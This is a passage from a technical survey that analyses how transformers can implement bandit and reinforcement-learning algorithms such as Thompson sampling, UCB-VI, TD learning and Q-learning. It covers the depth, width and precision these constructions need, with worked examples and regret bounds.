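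Assumption C requires any two available actions to differ by at least η > 0. Two nearly identical actions get nearly identical draws, so the probability that one beats the other jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as their predicted rewards cross. A small MLP can't approximate such a jump. But the MLP receives the rescaled actions x_k, which move closer together as evidence accumulates. In the example, arms A and B are √2 apart as feature vectors, but x_A and x_B are 0.27 apart after 14 pulls and would be 0.02 apart after 1,000 pulls of each arm. The proof uses the same η for the distance between the original actions and the distance between the rescaled ones. To account for the shrinking distance, M₀ would also have to depend on the horizon.

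The guarantee itself is also weaker than the one for soft LinUCB. With probability at least 1 − δ₀, it holds for every round and every action that

ln p_Thompson(a_{t,k} | history) − ln p_network(a_{t,k} | history) ≤ ε.

The probability is over the draw of the weights from the prior and the noise in the rewards, and the bound holds whatever rule chose the past actions. The theorem allows a small chance of failure because Gaussian noise and weights are unbounded, whereas a network of fixed size handles only a bounded range. With 10,000 rounds and δ₀ = 0.01, the proof covers noise of up to 5.4 standard deviations in any round. The LinUCB theorem avoids the problem by assuming bounded noise and weights.

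The inequality also limits the error in only one direction, whereas the LinUCB bound limits it in both. With ε = 0.01, every action gets at least 99% of the probability that Thompson sampling would give it. At most 1% of the total probability can therefore go to the wrong actions, but a very unlikely action may get many times its proper share. This is by design, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The MLP instead approximates a version in which the probability never drops below ε/(4K). With two arms and ε = 0.01, an arm that Thompson sampling would pull once in a million rounds gets pulled about once in 800. That is harmless when ε is small compared with 1/T, but harmful over a long horizon when it is not.

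Theorem 10 thus shows that a transformer can carry out every step of Thompson sampling except the last draw of an action, if the final MLP exists at a reasonable size. It doesn't show how to find the weights, although training a network to predict optimal actions pushes it towards Thompson sampling's action probabilities.

### When the network only predicts rewards

*PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained transformer as one component of Thompson sampling. The transformer is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), trained on many synthetic datasets to predict the outcome for a new case from a table of earlier cases. Its predictions approximate the Bayesian predictive distribution for the prior that generated the synthetic data. The experiments use a PFN called TabICLv2 without further training on bandits. The network predicts the reward of each arm, and code outside it estimates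 the uncertainty, draws a sample for each arm and picks the arm with the highest sample.

Thompson sampling needs a draw of each arm's mean reward from its posterior. The network's predictive distribution is the wrong one to sample from, because it describes the next reward, including noise. If the posterior for an arm's mean has variance 0.25 and the noise has variance 1, the next reward has variance 1.25, five times what Thompson sampling should use.

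The noise changes the choices considerably. With two such arms whose posterior means are 1 and 0, Thompson sampling picks the arm with the lower mean 8% of the time if the draws have the correct variance of 0.25, but 26% of the time if they have a variance of 1.25.

After 400 pulls per arm, the posterior variance is down to 0.0025 and Thompson sampling almost never picks the worse arm. The incorrect version, which samples rewards, still picks it 24% of the time because the noise variance stays at 1. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

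With win-or-loss rewards, a single prediction contains no information about the uncertainty in an arm's win rate, so that uncertainty has to come from somewhere else. For example, the next pull of arm A wins with probability 7/12 under the posterior Beta(7, 5), but also under Beta(700, 500), which takes over a thousand pulls to reach.

Tan and colleagues estimate the posterior variance of the mean reward from how much the network's predicted mean moves as it sees more data. If the prediction were a plain average, the i-th reward would move it by roughly the noise divided by i. Multiplying each squared movement by i² and averaging would then recover the noise variance, and dividing that by the number of rewards n would give the variance of the mean. The same calculation gives an estimate of the posterior variance for a PFN, provided its predictions converge regularly enough.

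The full calculation would run the network on every prefix of the history, meaning the first reward, the first two, and so on. PFN-TS uses only prefixes of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. For a history of 1,000 rewards, this takes nine prefixes. If the predicted mean changes by D_j between prefixes of length t_{j−1} and t_j, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/J) Σ_{j=1}^J [t_j t_{j−1}/(t_j − t_{j−1})] D_j²,

where J is the number of such changes. The code draws each arm's mean reward from a normal distribution centred on the prediction at the longest prefix, with variance V̂ divided by the length of that prefix. Tan and colleagues prove that V̂ converges to the right value as the history grows. With nine prefixes it averages only eight squared changes, so it is still a rough estimate at 1,000 rewards, and they report that it can be badly calibrated on short histories.

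Their regret bound adds a penalty to the regret of exact Thompson sampling under the PFN's prior. The penalty is

2B Σ_{t=1}^T (T − t + 1) ε_t,

where 2B limits the expected gap between any two arms, and ε_t is the largest share of probability that PFN-TS could misplace in round t. The factor T − t + 1 appears because one different action can change the whole remaining history. If ε_t stayed at 0.01, the penalty would exceed the largest possible regret after about 200 rounds. The bound therefore says little about a run of 10,000 rounds unless the sampling error shrinks quickly.

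### How PFN-TS performs

Tan and colleagues compare PFN-TS with six other bandit algorithms on eight synthetic problems and eight classification datasets from OpenML, a public repository. To turn classification into a bandit problem, they make each class label an arm and give a reward of 1 for the correct label. Each run lasts 10,000 rounds and begins with five pulls of every arm. Results are averaged over five runs. The table shows the final regret on six of the 16 problems for PFN-TS, Thompson sampling with a linear model, and Thompson sampling with Bayesian regression trees (BFTS).

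| Problem | PFN-TS | BFTS | Linear Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman (synthetic, nonlinear) | 233 | 680 | 15,691 |
| Linear (synthetic) | 261 | 570 | 67 |
| SynBART (synthetic, from BFTS's own prior) | 51 | 51 | 301 |
| GasDrift (OpenML) | 351 | 879 | 489 |
| Covertype (OpenML) | 3,441 | 3,642 | 3,458 |
| Shuttle (OpenML) | 681 | 108 | 640 |

PFN-TS has the lowest regret on all six nonlinear synthetic problems and on six of the eight OpenML datasets. Simpler models do better when their assumptions fit the problem. On the linear problem, for example, linear Thompson sampling has about a quarter of PFN-TS's regret. Some of PFN-TS's leads are too small to be meaningful after five runs, such as on Covertype, where its regret is 17 lower than linear Thompson sampling's, with a standard error of 458. PFN-TS does badly on Shuttle, where most of the seven arms give no reward for many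 rounds, which leaves little information for estimating the variance.

These comparisons change both the reward model and the exploration rule, so a good result may only mean that TabICLv2 predicts well. A separate test keeps the network and changes only the rule. Sampling noisy rewards does much worse than PFN-TS, as the variance calculation suggests. Always picking the arm with the highest predicted mean is sometimes competitive, but PFN-TS does better on harder problems. Good predictions therefore explain part of PFN-TS's performance, and sampling the mean reward improves it further on problems where exploration matters.

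Tan and colleagues also replayed data from Drink Less, a trial in which 349 people at risk of hazardous drinking received one of two phone notifications or none each day for 30 days. PFN-TS had the highest estimated value by the end but was behind BFTS at shorter horizons. These values were estimated from logged choices, since PFN-TS never chose a notification for a real participant.

### Sampling by generating the missing rewards

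A model that predicts only noisy rewards can also produce a draw of the mean by generating many rewards in sequence and averaging them. With a posterior variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 1, the average of m generated rewards has variance 0.25 + 1/m, because averaging shrinks the noise but not the uncertainty about the mean. The variance is 1.25 for a single reward and 0.26 for a hundred.

Each generated reward must go into the history before the model generates the next one. For arm B in the 14-pull history, the first generated pull wins with probability 3/6. If it wins, the next one wins with probability 4/7, and if it loses, with probability 3/7. Early wins make later wins more likely, so the long-run win rate settles at a different value each time the procedure runs. Those values follow the Beta(3, 3) distribution, which is B's posterior. If the model instead generated every reward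 with probability 3/6, the average would always end up near 0.5 and would not reflect the uncertainty about B's win rate.

In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) build a bandit algorithm on this principle. They train a sequence model on earlier bandit tasks to predict each arm's next outcome. In a new task, the algorithm fills in every outcome it has not seen, for all arms and all rounds up to the horizon. It then fits a policy to the completed table of outcomes and takes the action that policy recommends. With a perfect model, this procedure is exactly Thompson sampling, because the completed table is a draw from the posterior.

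For an imperfect model p, the average regret per round is at most

√(K H / (2T)) + √(2(ℓ(p) − ℓ(p*))).

H is the entropy of the best policy's choices, which measures how uncertain they are before the task starts. ℓ(p) is the model's expected prediction loss, and ℓ(p*) is the loss of a perfect model. The bound reduces exploration to a prediction problem, but it is useful only if the predictions are very accurate. The loss is summed over all arms and rounds, so with 10 arms and 500 rounds it covers 5,000 predictions. A total excess loss of just 0.005 allows a regret of 0.1 per round, however large T is. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a penalty is generally unavoidable, because a model that wrongly rules out the best arm may never try it.

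They tested the method with 10 arms and 500 rounds on simulated data and on a news recommendation task built from real articles, with 500 bandit tasks in each setting. It had lower regret than LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, and lower regret than greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax rules that used the same sequence model. The comparison with these last three rules is more informative because it isolates the benefit of generating whole sequences. But the sequence model was an MLP that received a summary of the history, not a transformer. The only transformer in the experiments was DistilBERT, a small language model that converted the news headlines into vectors. The regret bound would also apply if a transformer generated the rewards, but outside code would still fit the policy and choose the action.

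## Other algorithms that transformers can represent: planning, value learning, changing rewards and games

In a bandit, an action affects the current round's reward and what the player learns. In most reinforcement learning tasks, it also affects which situation comes next, so the reward for a good choice may come only several steps later. Researchers have built transformers that can run several algorithms for such tasks. Some explore as UCB does, while others only learn values from the actions they are given.

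### Planning with UCB-VI

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Here it has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At step h the player sees a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). The player does not know the rewards or the probabilities. It plays K episodes of the same MDP and so makes T = KH choices. A bandit is an MDP with one state and one step per episode.

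UCB-VI, which Azar, Osband and Munos proposed in 2017, extends the exploration bonus to this setting. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from the counts of earlier episodes, P̂_h(s′ | s, a) = N_h(s, a, s′)/N_h(s, a). It then works backward from the last step to the first:

Q̂_h(s, a) = min{H, r_h(s, a) + b_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′ | s, a) V̂_{h+1}(s′)},

V̂_h(s) = max_a Q̂_h(s, a), with V̂_{H+1} = 0.

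The bonus is b_h(s, a) = 2H √(ln(SAT/δ)/N_h(s, a)), where δ is a small failure probability and a count of zero is replaced by one. In each state the player takes the action with the highest Q̂.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and has led to state X six times and to state Y four times. If its bonus is 0.3 and the estimated values of X and Y are 1.2 and 0.9, the action's estimated value is 0.3 + 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.38. The estimated value of X may be high only because the player has hardly tried one of the actions there. The backward pass carries that uncertainty to earlier steps, so UCB-VI can plan a route to a state it needs to explore.

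Lin and colleagues construct a transformer for soft UCB-VI, which picks actions by a softmax over Q̂/τ. It has four stages.

| Stage | Layers | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Count transitions | 4 | O(HS²A) heads |
| Compute probabilities and bonuses | 1 | O(K²HS²A) hidden units |
| Work backward through the steps | 2H | 2SA heads, 3SA hidden units |
| Pick out the current state and step, divide by τ | 3 | O(HA) heads |

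Once each state, action and reward are together in one token, separate heads detect each combination of step, state, action and next state. Other heads subtract the matches that come from the current episode, because UCB-VI plans only with completed episodes.

The next layer avoids approximate division by using a table. For every pair of possible counts x and y, the MLP has a hidden unit

ReLU(1 − (N_h(s, a, s′) − x)² − (N_h(s, a) − y)²).

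This equals 1 if both counts match and 0 otherwise, because the counts are whole numbers. The unit's output weight is x/y, so the layer returns the exact ratio. The bonus comes from a similar table.

Each planning step then takes two layers. In the first, attention computes the inner product of the transition probabilities with the next step's values, and the MLP adds the reward and bonus and caps the sum at H. The second layer takes the maximum over actions. The four stages use 2H + 8 layers in total, regardless of the number of episodes, whereas the LinUCB network needs more layers as the run gets longer.

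According to Theorem 12 of Lin and colleagues, the network's probabilities equal those of soft UCB-VI exactly, with no error ε, because no stage stops an iterative method early. However, the published proof's formula for the maximum is wrong for more than two actions. It starts with the first action's value and adds every increase from one action to the next, so for values of 3, 1 and 2 it returns 4 instead of 3. Taking maxima in pairs fixes this and keeps the result exact, but the number of rounds grows with log₂ A. With five actions, each planning step then needs four layers, and the whole network needs 4H + 8.

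For H = 10, S = 10, A = 5 and K = 100, the theorem gives 28 layers (48 with this repair). The token vectors have a length of order HS²A = 5,000, and the widest MLP has about 50 million hidden units, up to constant factors. Almost all of these units are for the division tables, because each of the 5,000 transition counts has its own table of about 10,000 pairs.

At this size, soft UCB-VI barely learns in the 100 episodes it runs. Lin and colleagues set δ = 1/T, which makes the bonus 84/√N. At the last step, an action's estimate can fall below the cap of 10 only after 71 visits to the same state and action. The state's value falls only when all five actions have had that many visits, which would take at least 355 episodes, so at earlier steps every estimate stays at 10 and the algorithm chooses uniformly at random. It also does so at the last step unless random play visits one state-action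 pair 71 times, which is very unlikely. A network that always outputs equal scores would behave almost identically.

The regret bound for soft UCB-VI, Õ(H²√(SAK) + H³S²A) with τ = 1/K, is also uninformative here, because its second term is 500,000 and the regret over 100 episodes of 10 steps cannot exceed 1,000. A smaller bonus would let the algorithm learn sooner, and the same architecture would still be large enough because only the numbers stored in the tables would change.

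### Temporal-difference learning in linear attention

UCB-VI estimates a model of the environment and then plans with it, whereas temporal-difference (TD) learning updates value estimates directly, without a model. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) studies TD learning for policy evaluation, where the task is to estimate a state's value under a fixed policy. This value is the expected sum of future rewards, with each later reward discounted by a further factor γ.

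TD approximates the value of state s by ⟨w, φ(s)⟩, where φ(s) is a vector of known features. After a move from s to s′ with reward R, it changes the weights to

w + α (R + γ⟨w, φ(s′)⟩ − ⟨w, φ(s)⟩) φ(s),

where α is the step size. The expression in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward and the next state. The batch version averages this update over all n observed moves.

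Wang and colleagues use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the inner products themselves as weights. The token for move k holds φ_k, γφ′_k and the reward R_k, where φ_k and φ′_k are the features of the states before and after the move. A last token holds the features of the state to be valued, followed by zeros. Write y_k for the final entry of a token, which starts as the reward. One layer changes it to

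y_k + (1/n) Σ_j y_j ⟨Cφ_j, γφ′_k − φ_k⟩,

where the matrix C sets the step size. Let w be the average of the vectors R_j Cφ_j, which is the result of one batch TD step from zero. After the first layer, y_k equals R_k + ⟨w, γφ′_k − φ_k⟩, which is the TD error of move k under w. The second layer uses these errors in place of the rewards and so performs the second TD step, and each further layer adds another. No token ever contains w. In the last token, the same operation produces −⟨w, φ(s)⟩, and reversing the sign gives the estimated value.

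In an example with γ = 0.5 and C equal to the identity matrix, the two moves are X to Y, with reward 0, and Y to X, with reward 1. The first layer estimates a value of 0 for X and 0.5 for Y, because only the move from Y earned a reward. In the second layer, the estimate for X rises to 0.125 because X leads to Y, and the estimate for Y rises to 0.75. After 15 layers, both estimates are within 0.014 of the true values, 0.67 for X and 1.33 for Y.

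Wang and colleagues tested a 15-layer network with these weights on 300 randomly generated tasks that differed in their states, transitions, rewards and policies. With the weights fixed, the average error fell as the context grew. They also give constructions for other evaluation methods, including TD(λ), which spreads each error over earlier states, and residual gradient.

They also tested whether training produces weights that implement TD. They treated the transformer as an ordinary value function and trained it with TD on many random tasks. This rewarded good value estimates without constraining how the network computed them, yet the weights converged to those that perform TD in the forward pass. The network could also have implemented residual gradient, which replaces the update direction φ_j with φ_j − γφ′_j and needs only a different pattern of entries in the same attention matrix.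 The network therefore learned TD because of the training, not because of a limit of the architecture. Their theory explains only part of this result. For a single layer, it shows that TD training keeps the weights within a certain set containing the TD solution once they are in it, but not that training reaches that set.

Wang and colleagues call Lin and colleagues' networks overly complicated and point out that there is no evidence that training can produce them. Their own construction is much closer to what training produces, but it solves the easier problem of estimating the value of a given policy, which requires no exploration.

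### Keeping the algorithm's state in latent tokens

The networks so far recompute everything from the raw history every round. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that carries a small summary forward instead. At the end of each round, a fixed matrix maps the network's output vector to an update, which the system adds to a latent token in the next round's input. The weights do not change, and the network can discard the old history. Over T rounds, this design takes computation proportional to T, while rereading the whole history every round takes computation proportional to T².

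Their first target is the weighted majority algorithm. In each round, n experts each predict 0 or 1, and the learner makes a prediction and then sees the correct answer. Every expert starts with weight 1, and each correct prediction multiplies its weight by e^η, where η is the learning rate. The probability that the learner predicts 1 is the share of the total weight held by experts who predict 1. For example, suppose there are three experts and η = ln 2. One expert has been right five times and has weight 32, and the other two have each been right three times and have weight 8. If the first expert predicts 1 and the others predict 0, the learner predicts 1 with probability 32/48, or about 0.67.

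This rule suits softmax attention well. The latent token stores the logarithms of the weights as coefficients of n perpendicular vectors, one per expert. If the query is this token and the keys are the expert vectors, the attention scores are the log-weights. The softmax exponentiates and normalises them, which gives the weighted vote. The network updates the state by adding η to the coefficient of every expert who was right. Two layers, a constant number of heads and embeddings of length O(n) are enough for any horizon. The exact result assumes that there is no layer normalisation and that the attention used to route information between tokens is infinitely sharp. Anand and colleagues prove that, for a fixed horizon, sufficiently sharp finite attention makes the error arbitrarily small.

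Weighted majority is an algorithm for the full-information setting, where the learner sees how every expert did. Unlike UCB and Thompson sampling, it therefore doesn't have to use rounds to learn about options it has rarely chosen.

The second target is Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a) and after each move adds

α (r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

to the entry for the state and action just used. The transformer stores the table in A latent tokens, one column per action. In the first layer, attention fetches the relevant columns and the MLP reads off the entries for the old and new states. In the second, very sharp attention finds the best next action, and the MLP combines its value with the reward and the old entry. The result goes into the latent token of the executed action.

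The Q-learning construction also takes two layers, with embeddings of length O(S + A), compared with O(HS²A) for UCB-VI. The embeddings are much shorter partly because Q-learning is simpler, with no transition model, confidence bonus or backward pass. It updates its table for whatever actions the player takes, so a separate rule has to make the player explore, usually by choosing a random action at a fixed rate.

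Anand and colleagues then trained small transformers on both tasks. They compared continuous latent tokens with a discrete version in which each latent token had to be the embedding of a vocabulary item. For expert prediction, they used a two-layer model and four experts with accuracies between 0.3 and 0.9. The training loss covered only the final predictions, on sequences of up to 200 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the regret against the best expert was:

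| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Bayesian prediction | −27.9 |
| Continuous latent token | −21.1 |
| Weighted majority (multiplicative weights) | 4.9 |
| Discrete latent token | 146.1 |

Regret can be negative here because a combination of experts can beat the best single one. A linear probe recovered each expert's cumulative loss from the continuous token almost perfectly, so the model had learned to store the state that the construction predicts. But its votes were closer to Bayesian prediction than to the construction's weighted majority. Bayesian prediction reverses the advice of an expert who is usually wrong, whereas weighted majority only reduces that expert's weight.

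Anand and colleagues also generated data for which weighted majority with η = ln 4 is the Bayesian rule. The trained model's probabilities then differed from that algorithm's by 0.0015 on average. The architecture could represent weighted majority in both experiments, but training produced it only when it was the best rule for the data.

In the Q-learning experiment, a four-layer model learned to predict the greedy action of a Q-learner on random MDPs with at most eight states and four actions. Given the teacher's trajectories, the continuous version matched the teacher's greedy action on 87% of steps and the discrete version on 46%. When the models chose the actions themselves, with 20% of actions random, the continuous version obtained 44% of the optimal return and the discrete version 34%. Q-learning obtained 55% and a random policy 29%. The continuous version thus achieved a little over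 half of Q-learning's advantage over random play, despite its high agreement on the teacher's trajectories.

The discrete version is a weak baseline because, in the vocabulary of the weighted majority construction, a single token for four experts can take only ten values, far too few to record how often each expert has been right. The comparison shows that a richer memory helps, but not that latent tokens beat an ordinary transformer that can read the full history.

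### Changing rewards and opponents

UCB1 and Thompson sampling assume that each arm's mean reward stays the same. If the mean changes, old data become misleading. For example, if an arm has won 600 of 1,000 pulls and its win rate then drops to 0.2, its observed average will still be about 0.4 after another 1,000 pulls.

One remedy is to count only recent pulls, as sliding-window UCB does. The counting network needs only a small change to do this. With ReLU attention, one head at position i gives an earlier position j the score j − i + W, and a second head gives it j − i + W − 1. After the ReLU, the first score minus the second is 1 for the last W positions and 0 for older ones. The two heads can therefore add up counts and rewards over the window, and the rest of the UCB calculation can stay the same.

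EXP3, an algorithm for adversarial bandits, makes no assumption about how the rewards arise. It keeps a weight for each arm, much as weighted majority does for experts. It normally picks arms in proportion to their weights but makes a small share of its choices uniformly at random. If it picked arm i with probability p_i and received reward r, it multiplies that arm's weight by exp(ηr/p_i). Dividing by p_i compensates for seeing only the chosen arm's reward, so a reward of 1 counts as 10 if the arm had a 10% chance of being picked. EXP3's guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, but it compares EXP3 only with the best single arm over the whole run, so it doesn't ensure that EXP3 will follow a best arm that keeps changing.

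This problem also arises in games, because each player's rewards depend on an opponent who is also learning. *Transformers as Game Players* constructs transformers to run two algorithms for two-player zero-sum games with states, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In V-learning, each player runs an adversarial bandit rule in every state without seeing the opponent's choices. VI-ULCB controls both players and plans with upper and lower confidence bounds on the values. Both algorithms approximate a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

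### A general theorem

The algorithms in this section share a common form. Each keeps a state, updates it after every action and bases the next decision on it. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, write this as

a_t ~ G_t(· | s_t), s_{t+1} = U_t(s_t, a_t, x_t),

where s_t is the state, a_t the action and x_t the feedback. G_t is the decision rule and U_t the update. For UCB, the state consists of the round number and each arm's pull count and reward sum. For EXP3 it is the arm weights, and for Q-learning the value table and the current observation. SARSA and actor-critic, two other reinforcement learning methods, also fit.

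Their Theorem 4.1 covers any such algorithm over a fixed horizon H, which here means the total number of actions, not the length of an episode. For every ε > 0, there is a transformer of depth O(H) whose action probabilities are within ε of the algorithm's after every legal history. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the transformer and the algorithm give to the same set of actions.

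The theorem requires a finite number of actions, and states of bounded size and fixed dimension. The update and the decision scores must be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the input, and an MLP must be able to approximate them. Decisions must come from a softmax. UCB therefore has to sample from a softmax instead of always taking the highest-scoring action, and it needs small artificial counts to keep its divisions Lipschitz. Thompson sampling has to mix in a few random choices so that no action has probability zero.

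The construction gives each round a summary token for the algorithm's state. One block of attention and MLP fetches the previous state, the last action and the new feedback, and computes the next state. The network applies this block H times with the same weights, filling in one summary at a time, in order. A final block reads the latest summary and outputs the action scores. Unlike the main constructions for LinUCB and UCB-VI, this one uses standard softmax attention.

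Errors can build up. If each update can multiply the existing error by L and add a new error of at most e, the total after t rounds can reach e(1 + L + … + L^{t−1}). For L = 1 and 100 rounds this is 100e, but for L = 1.1 it is about 138,000e. The theorem still holds, because H is fixed and the MLP can be as accurate as necessary, but it doesn't specify how large the MLP must be.

Wu and colleagues also show that if the total return lies between 0 and B, the expected returns of the transformer and the algorithm differ by at most BHε. This follows from running both policies with the same random numbers, coupled so that they choose the same action as often as possible. The probability that they first choose different actions in any given round is at most ε, so the probability that they do so at some point in H rounds is at most Hε. If they do, their returns differ by at most B. Over 1,000 rounds,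 ε = 0.001 gives only the trivial bound B, and guaranteeing a difference of at most 1% of B requires ε = 0.00001.

The theorem is so broad that it supports only limited conclusions about exploration. Wu and colleagues note that any policy over a finite horizon fits the state-update-decision form if the state is the whole history. Only the regularity conditions therefore exclude any policies, and even a version of UCB that subtracts the bonus, and so avoids uncertain arms, satisfies them.

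The theorem also depends little on the architecture. The MLP computes the step specific to each algorithm, such as Bayes' rule or a confidence bonus, and attention only moves the state from one summary to the next. A recurrent network, which passes a state vector from round to round, could do the same with a single update per round. An ordinary transformer can't pass its internal state forward, so the construction recomputes the whole sequence of states by stacking updates. It uses 1,001 blocks for 1,000 actions, whereas the UCB-VI network handles a run of that length with a few dozen layers. Anand and colleagues avoid the stacking with latent tokens, which make the transformer recurrent.

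We learn more about transformers from the narrower constructions because they use operations that attention already performs. A softmax over log-weights computes a weighted vote, and a layer of linear attention computes a TD step. In the TD case, training also arrived at the constructed weights, which a general existence theorem could not show.

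## How much depth, width and precision the constructions need

The constructions range from two layers to one layer per round. The number of layers depends on the algorithm, the numerical method inside the network, and whether the network can carry a summary from one round to the next. In the table, bandits have K arms, d features and T rounds. UCB-VI has S states, A actions and E episodes of H steps, and weighted majority has n experts. τ is the temperature and ε is the permitted error.

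| Algorithm | Layers | Heads per layer | Token length | Hidden MLP units | Attention | What grows with the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft LinUCB | Õ(√T) | 4K | O(dK) | Õ(d + K√(Td/(τε))) | ReLU | Depth, MLP |
| Thompson sampling (linear) | Õ(√T) | Õ(K T^(1/4)) | Õ(K T^(1/4) d) | Õ(K(T^(1/4) d + M₀)) | ReLU | Everything |
| Soft UCB-VI | 2H + 8 | O(HS²A) | O(HS²A) | O(E²HS²A) | ReLU | MLP |
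| General state-update algorithm | O(T) | – | Depends on the state | No explicit bound | Softmax | Depth |
| Weighted majority, latent token | 2 | O(1) | O(n) | O(n) | Softmax | Only the sharpness of attention |
| Q-learning, latent tokens | 2 | – | O(S + A) | – | Softmax | Only the sharpness of attention |

Lin and colleagues prove the first three results, Wu and colleagues the fourth, and Anand and colleagues the last two. M₀ is the unspecified size of the MLP that turns posterior quantities into arm probabilities. The UCB-VI depth is the published figure, but it is too low when there are more than two actions.

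The MLP for soft LinUCB grows faster than the table suggests, because a longer run needs a lower temperature τ and a smaller error ε. For their regret bound, Lin and colleagues set τ at roughly 1/√T and ε at 1/T³. The number of hidden units per arm then grows as T^(9/4), a factor of 5.6 million at T = 1,000, while the depth barely changes.

### Where the square root of T comes from

The depth of the LinUCB network depends on the condition number κ of the ridge loss, which is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. If λ = 1 and every action has length 1, the curvature after 1,000 pulls is between 1 and 1,001 in every direction. If all the pulls went to the same action, the curvature reaches both extremes and κ is 1,001.

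Plain gradient descent multiplies the error in the flattest direction by 1 − 1/κ at each step, so reducing the error to 0.001 of its starting value takes about κ ln 1,000 steps, or 6,900 when κ = 1,000. Accelerated gradient descent multiplies the error by roughly 1 − 1/√κ at each step, so the same reduction takes about √κ ln 1,000 steps, or 220. Since κ grows in proportion to T, the number of accelerated steps grows as √T.

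The network in the proof needs more layers than that. Each round takes up two tokens and attention divides by the token's position, so after 1,000 rounds the steepest curvature is about 1/2, but the fixed step size allows for a curvature of 2. This mismatch raises the effective condition number to about 4,000 and the estimate to 440 steps. The proof also has to cover the largest ridge estimate any history could produce. With B_w and σ equal to 1, Lin and colleagues' formula gives 2,885 layers for the ridge estimate and another 1,923 for the widths at the same accuracy. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model that Anand and colleagues use as a baseline, has 61 layers.

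A network with too few of these layers explores too little. Suppose all 999 pulls so far went to arm A, so the width of the untried arm B should be 1. Accelerated gradient descent starts at zero and reaches a width for B of only 0.29 after 30 layers and 0.69 after 100. A's much smaller width is accurate by then, so using too few layers lowers the bonus of B, the arm that LinUCB should try.

### Reaching the same estimate with fewer layers

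The √T bound comes from using gradient descent. When the number of features is large, no method that uses only gradients can do much better than √κ steps. With few features, however, the conjugate gradient method finds the exact solution in at most d steps in exact arithmetic, whatever the horizon. For five features, that is at most five steps instead of hundreds. The method chooses each step size from the data, so the MLPs would have to compute a few divisions per step.

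Newton-type methods are fast even with many features. The version for matrix inversion starts with a rough guess M₀ for the inverse of a matrix G and repeats

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k G M_k.

Each Newton step squares the relative error in every direction. If M₀ is the identity matrix divided by the largest curvature, the error after k steps is (1 − 1/κ)^(2^k), so k Newton steps reduce the error as much as 2^k steps of plain gradient descent. Thirteen Newton steps are equivalent to 8,192 gradient steps, which is enough for the example with κ = 1,001.

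*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations in k + O(1) layers, with hidden states of length O(d). The method starts from a multiple of G instead of the identity and takes about 23 steps in the same example. The number of steps grows as log κ + log log(1/ε), so it grows only logarithmically in T.

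The vectors can be this short because the network doesn't need to write out the d × d matrix M_k. The token for pull j can hold the vector M_k a_j instead. For any action a,

M_k G M_k a = Σ_j ⟨a_j, M_k a⟩ M_k a_j,

which attention can compute as a sum over tokens, with d artificial pulls standing in for the ridge penalty. But this requires every token to use the same M_k, based on the whole history. In a network with causal attention, the token for an early pull has no access to later pulls. A bandit network could drop that restriction and reread the full history every round, but it would lose the single training pass over all rounds. It could also keep the whole matrix in its latest token, at the cost of tokens of length d² and a similar number of heads.

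Constructions of Newton steps vary in efficiency. Fu and colleagues note that an earlier design by Giannou and colleagues takes 13 layers per iteration. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) gives a construction that also takes 13 layers per step, but for a harder problem, logistic regression with a penalty. This is the relevant problem for bandits where an action's chance of winning depends on its features through a logistic curve. Transformers trained on this regression task, with five features and 26 examples, approximated Newton's method with fewer layers than the construction uses.

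Fu and colleagues also found fast convergence in transformers trained on linear regression. They fitted a separate output layer to each hidden layer and compared the resulting predictions with successive Newton iterates. Each middle layer advanced the prediction by about three iterations, and poorly conditioned data hardly slowed convergence. Most of these experiments had no label noise, and agreement between predictions doesn't establish that the network computes Newton steps. A footnote acknowledges later work in which a variant of gradient descent reaches the same rate. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a trained network needing √κ layers.

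For a fixed number of features d, a network can also replace depth with width. A single ReLU attention layer with 2d heads can collect every sum that the ridge estimate needs. One pair of heads uses plus and minus the first feature of each past action as scores, with the full action and its reward as values. This pair outputs the sums of the first feature times each feature and times the reward. The other pairs do the same for the remaining features. The MLPs then have to invert a d × d matrix, and the number of layers no longer depends on T.

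The width this takes grows quickly with the number of features, d. With two features, the inverse needs only a few products and one division. With five, the textbook formula for the determinant has 120 terms, each a product of five numbers. After 1,000 pulls of the same action, the determinant of G_t/1,000 is about 10⁻¹², so the products must be accurate to about 10⁻¹⁵ for the determinant to have a relative error of 0.001. An MLP that approximates products by straight segments would need more than ten million hidden units per product. Gaussian elimination takes far fewer operations, but it needs more layers because it performs them in sequence.

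Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, treat the transformer as an approximator of functions instead of algorithms. They do this because a network built to copy an optimization method also inherits its convergence problems, which are serious when the loss isn't convex. They prove that one network can learn any function from a broad class in context, including nonlinear ones. The network represents the unknown function as a combination of n general-purpose features and uses its layers to find the coefficients. But the error bound contains the ratio n/L, where L is the number of layers, so a network with more features also needs more layers. The theorem also assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which isn't true of a bandit history.

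### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

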